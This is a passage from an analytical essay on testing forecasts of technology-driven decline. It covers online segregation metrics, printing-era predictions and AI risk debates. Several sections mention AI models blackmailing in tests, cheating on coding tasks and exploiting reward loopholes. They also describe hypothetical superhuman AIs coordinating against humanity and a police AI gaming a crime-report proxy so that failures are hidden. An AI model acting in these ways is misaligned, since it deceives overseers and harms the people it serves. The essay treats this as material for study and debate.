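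The defender has a stronger case about the later effects. McLuhan thought the press was necessary to democratic government, but he did not say that losing classified ads would help extreme candidates win primaries. Even Gregory Martin, who studied the cuts to political reporting afterwards as one of Djourelova's co-authors, told Butts that he "didn't really anticipate" how concentrated they would be. It would be unreasonable to blame anyone in 1964 or 1995 for failing to predict an effect on congressional elections that took economists years to detect.

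The unpredictability of past transformations excuses vagueness only about distant effects. Someone in 1995 who wanted to warn that the internet would harm local democracy could have named the newspapers that depended most on classified ads and predicted that they would cut staff first. If those papers had kept their reporters after Craigslist arrived, readers of the forecast would have known within a few years that the harm would not happen in at least this way.

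## The 1996 forecast that the internet would divide people into separate communities

A forecast from December 1996 was much broader than McLuhan's, which concerned one trade's income. It addressed whether the internet would bring people together or sort them into groups that had little to do with each other. Many people at the time expected a "global village". Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson (1997) argued in *Electronic Communities*, revised from a conference paper they gave while at MIT, that either could happen, and they set out the conditions for each. The forecast could not name the companies that would matter, because Google did not exist until 1998, or Facebook until 2004.

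### Limited attention and a choice of neighbours

Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson started from the limit on how much people can take in. They calculated that reading just the pages that AltaVista, a search engine of the time, added to its index in a month would take more than five years. Someone who can reach millions of people still has time for only a few of them. Easier search across distance therefore changes who those few are, and if people prefer others like themselves, they may replace their neighbours with similar people farther away.

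In an example adapted from one in the paper, four villages each have a baker, a butcher and a brewer, and everyone has time for two regular contacts. Without the internet, each person talks to the other two in their village, which makes twelve pairs in total, all between different trades. Once the internet connects the villages, each person can reach eleven others instead of two. The bakers prefer each other's company, so each talks to two other bakers, and the butchers and brewers do the same. There are still twelve pairs, but none is between different trades.

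The opposite happens if all the bakers live in one village, the butchers in a second and the brewers in a third, and they are curious about other trades. Before the villages are connected, nobody talks to anyone in another trade. Afterwards, each baker can talk to one butcher and one brewer, and all twelve pairs are made up of people from different trades.

Better connection divides people if their tastes are narrower than the mix of people nearby, and integrates them if their tastes are broader. Having more time for contacts doesn't necessarily make people more integrated, because a baker with time for a third contact may choose the one remaining baker.

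Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson also thought that tastes could narrow with use, as when a wine lover ends up caring only about fine burgundies. They expected software to filter information for people, with or without their knowledge, much as social media feeds do now.

### Measuring separation without naming a platform

They proposed several ways to measure how separate people are. One compares what two people know or can learn from their contacts. In the mixed village, a baker has access to one person's knowledge of each trade, which we can write as the profile (1, 1, 1), and so does a butcher. After the connection the baker's profile is (3, 0, 0) and the butcher's is (0, 3, 0). The similarity of two profiles is the cosine of the angle between them:

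S = (P₁ · P₂) / (‖P₁‖ ‖P₂‖)

It equals the sum of the two profiles' entry-by-entry products, divided by the product of the profiles' lengths. The baker and the butcher start with a similarity of 1 and end with 0.

Another measure, the index of balkanized affiliation, is calculated from membership lists. For each pair of communities, the square of the number of shared members is divided by the product of the communities' sizes. The index is 1 minus the average of these values over all pairs. Two communities of 100 people with 80 members in common score 1 − 6,400/10,000, or 0.36. With 20 in common they score 0.96, and with none they score 1.

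This index shows how little preference it takes to divide people. In one of the paper's examples, twelve people of three types can all reach each other, but each has only two contacts. The index is 0.49 if they choose both contacts at random, and rises to 0.84 if each person reserves one contact for someone of the same type and chooses the other at random.

Neither formula depends on a particular technology. In 1996 a researcher could have applied the affiliation index to the members of Usenet newsgroups, which were online discussion boards, and ten years later to Facebook groups. Repeating the calculation every year would have shown whether people were separating long before anyone knew the final effect on public life. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson collected no such data. They warned that different measures can give conflicting results. As the twelve people in their example separate completely,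 an index of how thinly information is scattered through the population falls from 0.91 to 0.81, so on that measure they become less fragmented.

### The isolation index

The best-known test looked at political news. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline*, published in a journal the following year, borrowed the isolation index from research on racial segregation. For each news site they found the share of conservatives among the visitors who called themselves either conservative or liberal. The index is the average conservative share at the sites conservatives visit, minus the average conservative share at the sites liberals visit:

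S = Σ (Cⱼ/C)(Cⱼ/Vⱼ) − Σ (Lⱼ/L)(Cⱼ/Vⱼ)

Here Cⱼ and Lⱼ are the numbers of conservative and liberal visits to site j, Vⱼ is their sum, and C and L are the totals across all sites. The index is 0 if everyone uses the same site and 100 percentage points if conservatives and liberals never visit the same site.

Sites can differ visibly in their audiences even when the index is small. Suppose two sites get 100 visits each, with 64 conservative and 36 liberal visits at one and the reverse at the other. The average conservative visit is to a site that is 53.9% conservative and the average liberal visit is to one that is 46.1% conservative, so the index is only about 8.

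For online news in 2009, the two averages were 60.6% and 53.1%, which gives an index of 7.5. Gentzkow and Shapiro calculated the same index for older media and for personal contact.

| Setting | Isolation index |
|---|---|
| Broadcast television news | 1.8 |
| Magazines | 2.9 |
| Cable television news | 3.3 |
| Local newspapers | 4.1 |
| **Online news** | **7.5** |
| Random contact within a zip code | 9.4 |
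| National newspapers | 10.4 |
| Clubs, schools and places of worship | 14.5 |
| Workplaces | 16.8 |
| Neighbourhoods | 18.7 |
| Families | 24.3 |
| Trusted friends | 30.3 |

A later summary by the Benton Institute gives higher values of 4.7 for magazines and 4.8 for local newspapers. That puts magazines above cable television, but online news still ranks above every older news medium except national newspapers.

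Online news therefore separated people much less than their friendships did. But the comparison probably exaggerates the gap. The figures for friends, family, workplaces and neighbourhoods come from a survey that asked people how many acquaintances they were "pretty certain" were strongly liberal or strongly conservative, which excludes moderates and anyone who keeps quiet about politics. If people met others in their zip code at random, the index would be 9.4, which is not far above the index for online news.

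The comparison with older media is less comforting. Zuckerman, in *Is the internet making us more partisan?*, pointed out that isolation was at least twice as high online as in cable news, which many commentators already criticised for partisanship. Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated that, without the internet, the isolation index for all news media combined would fall from 4.9 to 3.8. But they found no increase in online segregation since 2004, although their data for the earlier years were cruder.

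The index stayed low partly because of publishers, which the 1996 model leaves out. Reporting costs about the same however many people read it, so a publisher gains by appealing to a wide audience. The four largest news sites received more than half of all visits, and their audiences were politically mixed. Audiences were far more divided across sites outside the top 50, with an index of 21.3, but few people relied on those sites alone. Visitors to the site of Rush Limbaugh, a conservative radio host, were more likely than the typical online news reader to have visited the *New York Times* site.

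The comparison with television may have changed since then. In *Quantifying partisan news diets in Web and TV audiences*, Muise and colleagues studied the years 2016 to 2019 and counted people with a mostly partisan news diet instead of averaging over visits. They found that such people were more common among television viewers than among online news audiences, according to PsyPost's *Partisan segregation more prominent among TV audiences than online news audiences*.

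### From sites to stories

A site can have a mixed audience even if its individual stories don't. If half of a site's readers are conservatives who read only one columnist, and the other half are liberals who read only another, the isolation index is 0 for the site and 100 for the columns. To address this, Gentzkow and Shapiro looked at two days when most visitors were presumably reading about the same event, the 2007 shootings at Virginia Tech and the 2008 presidential election. The index was no higher than usual on those days. But this is weak evidence about ordinary days, when readers have more to choose from.

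Facebook gave researchers a way to follow individual stories. Its feed, an early example of software that optimizes a proxy, ranks posts by how users are likely to respond. The company's own researchers (Facebook, 2015) reported that 29.5% of the serious news shared by people's friends came from the other political side, compared with 28.9% of what they saw in their feeds and 24.9% of what they clicked on. On these figures, the ranking reduced the share from the other side very little, and people's own choices about what to click reduced it more.

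During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Facebook's owner, Meta, on a much larger set of studies. One of these, *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2023), used aggregated data on 208 million American users to compare the political news that could have appeared in people's feeds with what did appear and what people responded to. Ideological segregation was high and rose from each stage to the next. The study also found a substantial body of news that only conservatives consumed, and no equivalent among liberals.

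Messing (2023), in *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?*, objected that the feed's ranking appears to increase segregation only when researchers group stories by website. When they count each story separately, segregation is higher before ranking, and ranking makes no meaningful difference overall. Messing used to work at Facebook and co-wrote its 2015 study, but his objection uses the new study's own figures. González-Bailón and Lazer replied that ranking did increase segregation for stories posted by users and by Pages (the public accounts of organisations and celebrities), and greatly reduced it for stories posted in groups. Both sides can be right, since opposite effects can cancel out in an average, as in Elster's example of television violence.

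The collaboration also ran experiments that changed some people's feeds. One, with about 23,000 users, replaced the ranked feed with a newest-first feed. Messing's *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023) reports that people with the ranked feed saw less political content from like-minded sources than those with the newest-first feed. A second experiment, described in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut like-minded content in people's feeds by about a third, and another removed reshared posts. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* reports that none of the three experiments changed political attitudes.

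These experiments covered only one election season, so they can't rule out effects that build up over years. They also test whether like-minded groups make their members more extreme, which Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson mentioned only as a possible further effect. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017), in *Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization*, found that polarization in America grew most among the groups least likely to go online, which is another reason to doubt that the internet was its main cause.

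More recent work strengthens the case for measuring by story rather than by outlet. Green, McCabe and colleagues (2025) argue that measuring by outlet can misjudge the partisan appeal of individual stories, especially at outlets that seem moderate. In *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2025) used a language model to score the slant of nearly every serious news article that the top 100 American outlets published online in 2019. They call the difference between what Republicans and Democrats read on Facebook "arguably high", and find that much of it comes from people choosing congenial articles within the same outlet. Online news in 2009 was therefore probably less mixed than the index of 7.5 for news sites suggested.

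### Neighbours who already agree

News is only an indirect test of the 1996 forecast, which was mainly about whom people have contact with. *The relationship between offline partisan geographical segregation and online partisan segregation* (2025) is a more direct one. It uses the voter files of 180 million Americans and, for those matched to a Twitter account, compares the politics of their neighbours with the politics of their Twitter network. The median Democrat scored 0.71 for isolation among fellow Democrats offline and 0.66 on Twitter, and the median Republican's equivalent scores were 0.57 and 0.51. Twitter users aren't typical voters, and living near someone is not the same as talking to them. Still, on this evidence people's online networks were slightly more mixed than their neighbourhoods.

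This result counts against one of the forecast's premises, that geography "imposes an unavoidable heterogeneity", as Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson put it. In a village, for example, the baker has to talk to the butcher. But many Americans already live, work and make friends with people on their own political side. Better connection reduces their contact with the other side only if their tastes are even narrower than their surroundings. The mechanism may be sound but have little effect here, because that condition may not hold.

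They also predicted that time online would replace time with people nearby. The US Surgeon General's 2023 advisory on loneliness, cited in *Socializing Alone* (2026), reports that Americans' time with friends fell from about an hour a day in 2003 to 34 minutes in 2019. The drop fits the prediction, but the figures alone don't show that people spent the lost time online. Nearly all the other evidence is about American party politics, but the forecast also covered professions, hobbies and ethnic groups, where the match between people's tastes and their neighbourhoods may be quite different.

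### Whether the forecast was too safe

The paper concludes that "no single scenario is inevitable". Taken alone, that sentence can't be wrong, because it allows people to become more divided, less divided or neither. But the paper also gives conditions under which contact between groups should fall as connections improve. People must be able to reach everyone, have limited time and want a narrower set of contacts than their surroundings provide. If contact between groups rises under those conditions, the model is wrong.

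Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson did not measure what people wanted, which is a weakness of the forecast. A defender could infer preferences from the outcome, saying that people who separated must have preferred their own kind and people who mixed must have liked variety, so no outcome could count against the model. To avoid this, someone would have had to measure preferences first, for instance by asking the residents of a town that was about to get the internet whom they talked to and whom they would like to talk to. If most wanted to talk to a narrower range of people than they already did, the model predicts that they will mix less after a few years online.

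Even then, the test would mostly be of the forecast's assumptions. It is close to a truism that people with limited time will choose the contacts they prefer once they can reach them. But the forecast also assumes that people's neighbours are more varied than their tastes, that online contact replaces local contact, and that nothing else pushes people together, and any of these could be false. The first looks doubtful for American politics, and the success of large news sites with mixed audiences counts against the third.

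Researchers could discover all this even though the forecast didn't mention any specific platform. The missing detail mattered more to people designing platforms. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) cites evidence that ideological segregation is stronger on Facebook than on Reddit, which is organised around discussion topics, a difference nobody could have predicted from the 1996 model. But an optimist who expected a global village could have accepted every step of the model and disputed only what people wanted from the internet. A survey could have begun to settle that dispute in 1996.

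## Three other uses of unpredictability in the AI debate

The reply from history uses the unpredictability of past transformations to defend vague forecasts of decline. Others in the AI debate start from much the same premise and reach different conclusions. The economist Tyler Cowen uses it to argue against forecasts of catastrophe. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use it to decide how far ahead to look. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who forecast catastrophe, argue that people can sometimes predict an outcome without knowing how it will happen.

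### Cowen's case for agnosticism

Cowen makes his argument in the Marginal Revolution blog post *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He writes that when printing was new, nobody "had any real idea of the changes it would bring", and that the same was largely true of fossil fuels. In his view, people can imperfectly predict a radical technology's effects in the short term, but not in the medium or long term. He concludes that the right response to forecasts of AI catastrophe is "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as fairly unlikely. He therefore refuses to debate the pessimists step by step.

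He also suspects that such debates mislead their participants. Destroying is easier than creating, so it is easier to tell a story that ends in destruction than to explain how a future society would work. He thinks people become gloomier the longer they reason about a future they know little about. This is a good point, and it applies to slow decline too. People in 1780 could easily picture a weaver losing his work, but not his great-grandson repairing telephones. Still, this is only a reason to distrust how convincing a gloomy story feels, and the story may be true anyway.

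The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to conclude that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. He asks readers to suppose that astronomers spot an alien starship, a hundred miles long, approaching Earth. Nobody would know what it was going to do, and hardly anybody would find that reassuring.

Alexander looks for a better version of Cowen's argument and considers three. One is to assign zero probability to anything unproven. He compares this to doctors telling people to relax about the new coronavirus because no study had shown that it could spread between humans, which it then did. Another relies on base rates. People have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture and none has wiped out humanity, so the chance that the next one will is close to zero. Alexander answers that a more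 intelligent human species has appeared about a dozen times and its predecessor died out each time, which gives an extinction rate of nearly 100%. His account of human evolution is debatable, since nobody knows how much the newer species contributed to those extinctions. But he only needs to show that the estimate depends on the choice of comparison, and Cowen gives no argument for his.

The remaining version counts scenarios. The aliens might be missionaries, or scientists, or traders who need uranium, or long dead. If someone lists a hundred possibilities and the aliens kill everyone in only one of them, the danger seems to be 1%. Alexander objects that the possibilities on such a list aren't equally likely or equally specific. One of his examples, that the aliens' religion requires them to give gingerbread cookies to one civilisation every 555 galactic years, shouldn't count for as much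 as "the aliens want to study us".

A shorter list shows how arbitrary the counting is, because the result changes even though we learn nothing new about the ship. Suppose the aliens will either study us, trade with us, ignore us or kill us. If we count these as equally likely, the chance of death is 25%. If we divide "study us" into study by seven kinds of scientist, there are ten outcomes and the chance of death is 10%. If we instead divide "kill us" into seven methods, seven of the ten outcomes are fatal and the chance is 70%.

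Alexander's own rule for total ignorance has the same problem. He thinks someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. But "the aliens will mainly study us", "the aliens will mainly trade with us" and "the aliens will kill us" can't each have a probability of 50%, because at most one can be true. Ignorance alone can't support a pessimist's number any better than an optimist's. Alexander puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33%, but he says he reached this number by thinking about the question a lot and doesn't present it as a result of the rule.

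His summary is also a little unfair, because Cowen doesn't simply say that AI will be fine. Cowen expects it to overturn most people's "apple carts" and to do a large absolute amount of harm. He supports research on making AI safe and has funded some of it. He wants to go ahead partly for two reasons that don't depend on the comparison with the printing press. He thinks the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway, and he would rather have America lead than China.

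But Cowen also expects the good to outweigh the bad considerably. This is a medium- or long-term forecast, which he says nobody can make. As in the strong version of the reply from history, he gives a general direction and asks readers to excuse the lack of detail. If radical agnosticism is correct, it rules out Cowen's optimism along with Yudkowsky's pessimism. Cowen supports his forecast by noting that printing and fire turned out well. He would choose the printing press again "in a heartbeat", even though he connects it with the Wars of Religion and Mao's Red Book. But that judgement relies on five centuries of hindsight, so nobody could have made it in 1450.

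### What people said about printing at the time

Cowen's premise is also too strong. Johannes Gutenberg was printing in Mainz by the early 1450s, and people soon began to describe what his invention would do.

People who saw the first printed books noticed their quality and price first. In 1455 the future Pope Pius II wrote to a cardinal about printed pages of a Bible, which he said the cardinal could read without his glasses. In 1468 Giovanni Andrea Bussi, a bishop who edited classical texts for printers, told the pope that books which used to cost a hundred gold pieces now cost twenty or less. Most of the early warnings about printing followed from this fall in price.

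Niccolò Perotti, an Italian scholar, had welcomed printing. By 1471 he was so angry about the errors in a printed edition of Pliny that he wanted the pope to appoint someone to check texts before they went to press. A few years later Filippo de Strata, a friar in Venice, complained to the city's ruler that printers sold indecent books cheaply enough to corrupt the young, and that scribes were losing their livelihoods.

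The Church worried most about heresy. In 1479 Pope Sixtus IV authorised the University of Cologne to act against people who printed, bought or read heretical books. In 1485 the archbishop of Mainz banned unlicensed translations into German because he feared uneducated readers would misunderstand Scripture. In 1487 Pope Innocent VIII ordered printers to get the Church's approval before publishing. In his bull, he described printing as very useful for spreading good books but very harmful if used to spread bad ones.

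These orders imply that if the Church did not control the presses, printers would sell heretical books faster than bishops could confiscate them, and heresy would reach people it could not reach before. Contemporaries could have checked this. The popes would have been wrong if heretical books had stayed as rare as they were before printing, or if towns with presses had been no more open to heresy than towns without them.

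They turned out to be right. Martin Luther published his attack on indulgences in 1517, and over the next three years printers probably sold more than 300,000 copies of his writings. In 1522 he published a German New Testament, the kind of book the archbishop had tried to keep from untrained readers. The economist Jared Rubin estimated in 2014 that having a press by 1500 made a city 52 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1530. Prosperous cities were more likely to have a press, so he used each city's distance from Mainz to separate the effect of printing from that of wealth.

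The popes deserve only some of the credit. They had fought heresy for centuries and would probably have distrusted any new way of spreading ideas. None of them predicted a permanent split in the Western Church, let alone newspapers or modern science. Other early forecasts failed. In 1492 the German abbot Johannes Trithemius argued that printed books would soon perish because they were made of paper, while parchment could last a thousand years. Libraries still hold many thousands of the paper books printed in his lifetime.

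So Cowen is right about the final effects of printing but wrong that nobody had any real idea what was coming. The Wars of Religion, one of his own examples, grew partly out of a danger that Pope Innocent had described thirty years before Luther's protest. Innocent gave a cause and a condition, as the weak version of the reply from history requires, though he named no heretic, date or town.

### The horizon of Narayanan and Kapoor

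Narayanan and Kapoor draw a more modest lesson from history. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue that AI is "normal" in the way electricity and the internet were, so its effects can still be enormous. They write that when the first Industrial Revolution began, people could usefully have imagined life in an industrial world and prepared for it, but that trying to predict electricity or computers would have been futile.

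They therefore end their description at a world where AI is far more advanced than it is today but people and organisations still control it. They do not claim that progress will end there, and they write "We do not know" about what comes next.

This is a sensible place to draw the line, and Popper's argument about future knowledge allows it. Someone in 1780 could have asked what would happen to towns, wages and poor relief if steam engines drove most of the mills, without knowing about the dynamo. But the line depends on inventions, so Narayanan and Kapoor need a claim about speed to turn it into a number of years. The first public power stations opened about a century after 1780, so a good picture of a steam-powered world would have stayed useful for most of that time. If AI goes through a change of the same size in ten years, a forecast of the next stage will be useful for ten years at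 most.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the change to take decades. They distinguish inventing new AI methods from developing products, and both from the slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. The last steps slow the whole process, especially where mistakes can do serious harm. One of their examples is a tool that the medical software company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, by which point the doctor usually suspects an infection.

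They also cite an August 2024 survey which found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The survey took place less than two years after the first mass-market product, so it shows a slow start but can't show how long the whole process will take.

Unlike Cowen, Narayanan and Kapoor offer predictions to test whether AI is behaving like a normal technology. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They also expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI systems. Their theory would be weakened if these predictions failed, although the one about persuasion will be hard to test. They don't accept an experiment in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, since people often give to charity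 anyway. To satisfy them, a test would have to ask people to do something more harmful to themselves, and few ethics committees would approve that.

The essay permits forecasts of slow decline, and it contains some. Narayanan and Kapoor list concentration of power, the decline of the free press and democratic backsliding among the dangers of normal AI, and they cite the harsh conditions of early industrial cities as a precedent. They think these dangers are serious but unlikely to be existential. They and someone who expects people to lose control altogether therefore disagree mostly about the mechanism. They predict that market forces will keep people in charge, because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." Where firms compete by cutting safety, governments can stop them, as they did with steamboats and meatpacking.

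Narayanan and Kapoor offer social media as their own counterexample. TikTok pushed its competitors to rely more on automatic recommendations, regulators were slow to act, and researchers still disagree about how much harm the platforms caused. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport, where everybody can see a crash, and others to resemble social media. People who expect slow decline think the second group will be much larger. Both sides could learn something now by tracking whether companies that remove human checks lose or gain customers.

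The law professor Paul Ohm, writing for Jotwell in June 2026, stretches the industrial analogy into an argument that new laws against the catastrophic risks of artificial general intelligence would be premature because they would aim at the wrong targets. When he quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's passage, he replaces some of their words with his own in brackets. They wrote that people will be better able to prepare once the world they describe, which has no superintelligence, has arrived. Ohm changes this to once AI models have achieved superintelligence. Under the original wording, lawmakers could reconsider before such systems exist, but under Ohm's they would have to wait until afterwards.

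In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan prefer to prepare for dangers they can't foresee by building resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, rather than by restricting which models companies may release. When worms began to spread across the early internet, companies paid people to report flaws and got better at repairing them, and governments did not ration computers. The companies' practices helped against attacks that nobody had thought of yet.

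The essay also concedes that attackers do not have to wait while organisations slowly adopt AI. Slow adoption is the main reason it gives for expecting the next stage to be decades away, so that reason offers no such reassurance about misuse. On misuse, the essay relies on defenders keeping up with attackers, which is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

### A predictable end to an unpredictable game

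In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI systems trained by anything like current methods will develop preferences that conflict with ours, and that once such systems are powerful enough, everyone will die, though they don't claim to know how. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of the book, quotes a passage in which thousands of superhuman AI systems wait for the right day to turn on humanity together. According to the passage, the future could go many different ways, but they "all lead to the same place".

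Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that he could not predict the moves Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, would make against a much weaker player, but could predict that Kasparov would win. Someone who could predict every move would be as good at chess as Kasparov.

Chess players can even put a number on the prediction. In the Elo rating system, the expected score of a player who is rated d points above her opponent is:

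E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A player rated 400 points above her opponent can expect to score 0.91 per game, and a player rated 800 points above can expect 0.99. A spectator who knows the two ratings can bet on the result without knowing how either player will open.

The ratings come from earlier games, so the spectator has a great deal of evidence. Predicting the winner also commits her to some expectations about the middle of the game, even if she doesn't predict the moves. The stronger player should usually be ahead by the thirtieth move, and if the beginner has won a rook by then, the spectator should start to doubt the ratings.

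Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the founders of Mechanize, think Yudkowsky and Soares have no such expectations. The three founders object that the theory behind the outcome seems to fit whatever AI systems do, not that the path is missing. When a chatbot is friendly, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that its makers trained it to sound that way, so its manner is weak evidence about its motives, but they count it as support when a model blackmails someone in a test or cheats on a coding task.

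Barnett and his co-founders compare this with a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies would also fit the theory that he plans to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not anticipate today's language models or how easily companies could make them behave well, and later said their theory had been compatible with both.

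The essay calls the theory unfalsifiable, but it also claims that the theory would most naturally predict that people would catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, which had rarely if ever happened by November 2025. These charges don't fit together well, because a theory that makes such a prediction can be shown to be wrong. Both can be true only if Yudkowsky and Soares changed the theory's meaning after the prediction failed, which is what Popper accused the Marxists of doing.

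Mechanize's alternative has a similar weakness. The founders argue that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are familiar human behaviour, so they fit a theory of "human drives" better than one of alien drives. But people have done almost everything, so it is hard to think of conduct that would count against the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares offer a candidate, the strange behaviour of models given bizarre inputs designed to confuse them. The founders set this aside on the grounds that future systems need not face such inputs.

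### Replies to the charge

Several readers on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to a repost of the Mechanize essay. One argued that a logical argument is evidence too, and that there are good reasons to expect dangerous behaviour only in very capable systems. When researchers provoke such behaviour in weaker models to show that it is possible, critics dismiss the experiment as artificial. Another thought the argument about alien motives was beside the point, because a single superintelligent human with ordinary selfish motives would be dangerous enough.

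If dangerous behaviour stays hidden until systems are very capable, then the behaviour of today's systems, good or bad, is not much evidence for or against the theory. A defender who discounts friendly chatbots for this reason must also discount the cases of blackmail.

A third reader denied that Yudkowsky deserves credit when models find loopholes in their instructions. Researchers described this behaviour in 1998, when they trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle towards a goal. They rewarded it for approaching the goal but forgot to penalise it for moving away, so it rode in circles. Many people who expect no catastrophe would have predicted that later models would also find loopholes, so the behaviour is weak evidence that Yudkowsky is right to expect one.

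The two sides also disagree about whether engineers will be able to learn from their mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that humanity gets only one attempt, because a superintelligence that wanted to kill us would succeed. Mechanize's founders answer that most technologies get safer from one version to the next, and that AI systems will spend a long time too strong to switch off easily but too weak to take over, a position they say Microsoft is in.

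*Contra Collier on IABIED*, which answers a different critic with a similar argument, compares the situation to an asteroid that astronomers detect late. Engineers' knowledge of rockets helps, but they have only one chance to deflect it. The comparison shows that gradual progress does not guarantee a second chance. But the paper also admits that nobody knows whether the first truly dangerous system will behave much like earlier ones or will be the first to scheme seriously. That makes the forecast less like a bet on Kasparov, whose rating is useful only because his play stays much the same from one day to the next.

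### Decline without an opponent

The result of a chess game between Kasparov and a beginner is predictable mainly because Kasparov keeps adjusting to surprises. When the beginner finds a good move, Kasparov looks for another way to win, so most surprises don't change the result. In a story of slow decline, nobody has that role. Companies, public agencies and voters each have their own goals, and none of them needs to want people to lose control. If a strike or a court ruling interrupts the decline, there may be nobody looking for a way around it.

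An outcome can still be predictable without an opponent if some constraint pushes events toward it. Suppose 50 boats fish a lake that holds 10,000 tonnes of fish and adds 2,000 tonnes a year. If each boat lands 60 tonnes a year, the total catch of 3,000 tonnes shrinks the stock by 1,000 tonnes in the first year, and by more each year after that because fewer fish are left to breed. Nobody can tell which boat will catch the last fish, and no crew wants the stock to collapse, but an observer can forecast that it will. She can check her forecast within a few years, because each crew should need more and more days to catch its 60 tonnes.

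Unlike the chess beginner, the crews can avoid the predicted outcome by agreeing to limit their catch. If each boat lands 40 tonnes, the total catch equals the yearly growth and the stock holds steady. A forecast of collapse is therefore only as good as the forecaster's reasons for thinking that the crews won't agree, or will cheat if they do.

Someone who predicts slow AI-driven decline needs an equivalent of the catch and the growth rate for a fishery. The obvious candidate is competition. If firms that leave decisions to AI always beat firms that leave them to people, it doesn't matter which firm starts. The forecast would then rest on something others can measure, rather than on the comparison with a chess opponent. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that badly controlled AI loses money directly challenges this argument. The forecaster would also have to explain why governments, which regulated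 steamboats, could not impose the equivalent of a fishing quota on AI. Without that explanation, she lacks the grounds that justify confidence in the chess prediction.

### What each argument would have to add

The unpredictability of printing or steam is compatible with all of these conclusions, so each argument needs other support. Cowen has to explain why people can foresee that AI's benefits will exceed its harms when they can foresee so little else. The reason he suggests in passing is that more widely available intelligence would help with other existential risks. If he picked one of those risks and described the progress he expected within a few years, he would be making the kind of short-term forecast he thinks people can make.

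Narayanan and Kapoor are in a better position because the premise they need is about speed, which statisticians can track, for example by measuring how many hours people work with AI or how many years a new method takes to reach routine use in hospitals. If those years shrink to months, Narayanan and Kapoor will have to look further ahead than they wanted to.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires AI systems that are strong enough to defeat us and have aims that conflict with ours. Researchers can measure strength as it grows. Aims are much harder to measure, because Yudkowsky and Soares discount models' statements about themselves, while Mechanize discounts how models behave under artificial pressure. Before anyone ran an experiment, the two sides would have to agree on it and on which results would count against each side.

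## Christiano's account of slow loss of control

Yudkowsky and Soares forecast that AI systems will defeat humanity. Part I of *What failure looks like* describes a loss of control that doesn't require AI systems to oppose humanity, at least at the start. In this scenario, AI systems pursue the targets that people gave them, and people gradually lose the ability to decide where society is going.

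Christiano compares persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping Bob work out whether he should. Someone trying to persuade Bob can test many approaches and keep whichever works. Trial and error can't be used to help Bob decide, because no quick result shows whether he has ended up with the kind of society he wants. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so Christiano expects society to get better at reaching measurable goals much faster than it gets better at reaching goals that are hard to measure.

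### A police force and its figures

In Christiano's law enforcement example, a police force uses AI to improve its score on a proxy for its goal. When a better score no longer serves the goal, people repair the proxy. Eventually the repairs become too hard for people to work out.

Suppose a town has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report 600 of them. The police ask an AI system to reduce the number of reports. Extra patrols would prevent 50 burglaries and so remove 30 reports. A longer reporting form would prevent no burglaries, but it would remove 100 reports if it discouraged enough victims to lower the reporting rate from 60% to 50%. A system that aims only to reduce reports would therefore choose the longer form.

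A researcher could check the first step by reading the contracts under which police forces buy AI systems to see what targets they set. Christiano's argument also depends on machine learning helping more with those targets than with goals that are hard to measure. He would be wrong if forces that used AI improved as much at calming disputes or treating victims decently as they did at meeting their targets, or if a system told simply to make the town safer reliably did what the police chief meant.

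In the second step, recorded crime diverges from actual crime. Once the new form is in use, the police record 500 burglaries, while a survey of residents still finds about 1,000. Christiano expects such gaps to grow until the police mostly create a false sense of security, hide their failures and suppress complaints. Long before that, researchers could compare police figures with victim surveys, insurance claims and hospital admissions. The gap should widen fastest in the forces that rely most on AI. If it grew no faster there than elsewhere over several years, that would be evidence against his account.

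The comparison with other forces matters because police figures go wrong without AI too. In July 2026 the inspector general of Washington, D.C. reported on ten years of the city's crime statistics. *Washington crime stats system experienced a 'systemic breakdown' of internal controls* (Fields, 2026) says the report traced classification errors to the 2013 loss of an independent unit that had reviewed the figures. FOX 5 DC's *Decade-long breakdown in DC crime reporting revealed in inspector general report* adds that some changes to police reports left no trace, and that nobody independent checked whether a crime's category matched the officer's description. The inspector general did not find that anyone had deliberately falsified the figures. A congressional committee had claimed that the former police chief pressed commanders to do so, and SAN's *Top DC police brass on leave after crime stat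 controversy* reports that 13 officers were on leave for reasons generally connected with crime reporting. Homicides, which are hard to record as a lesser crime, fell from 274 in 2023 to 128 in 2025, so part of the reported improvement was probably real.

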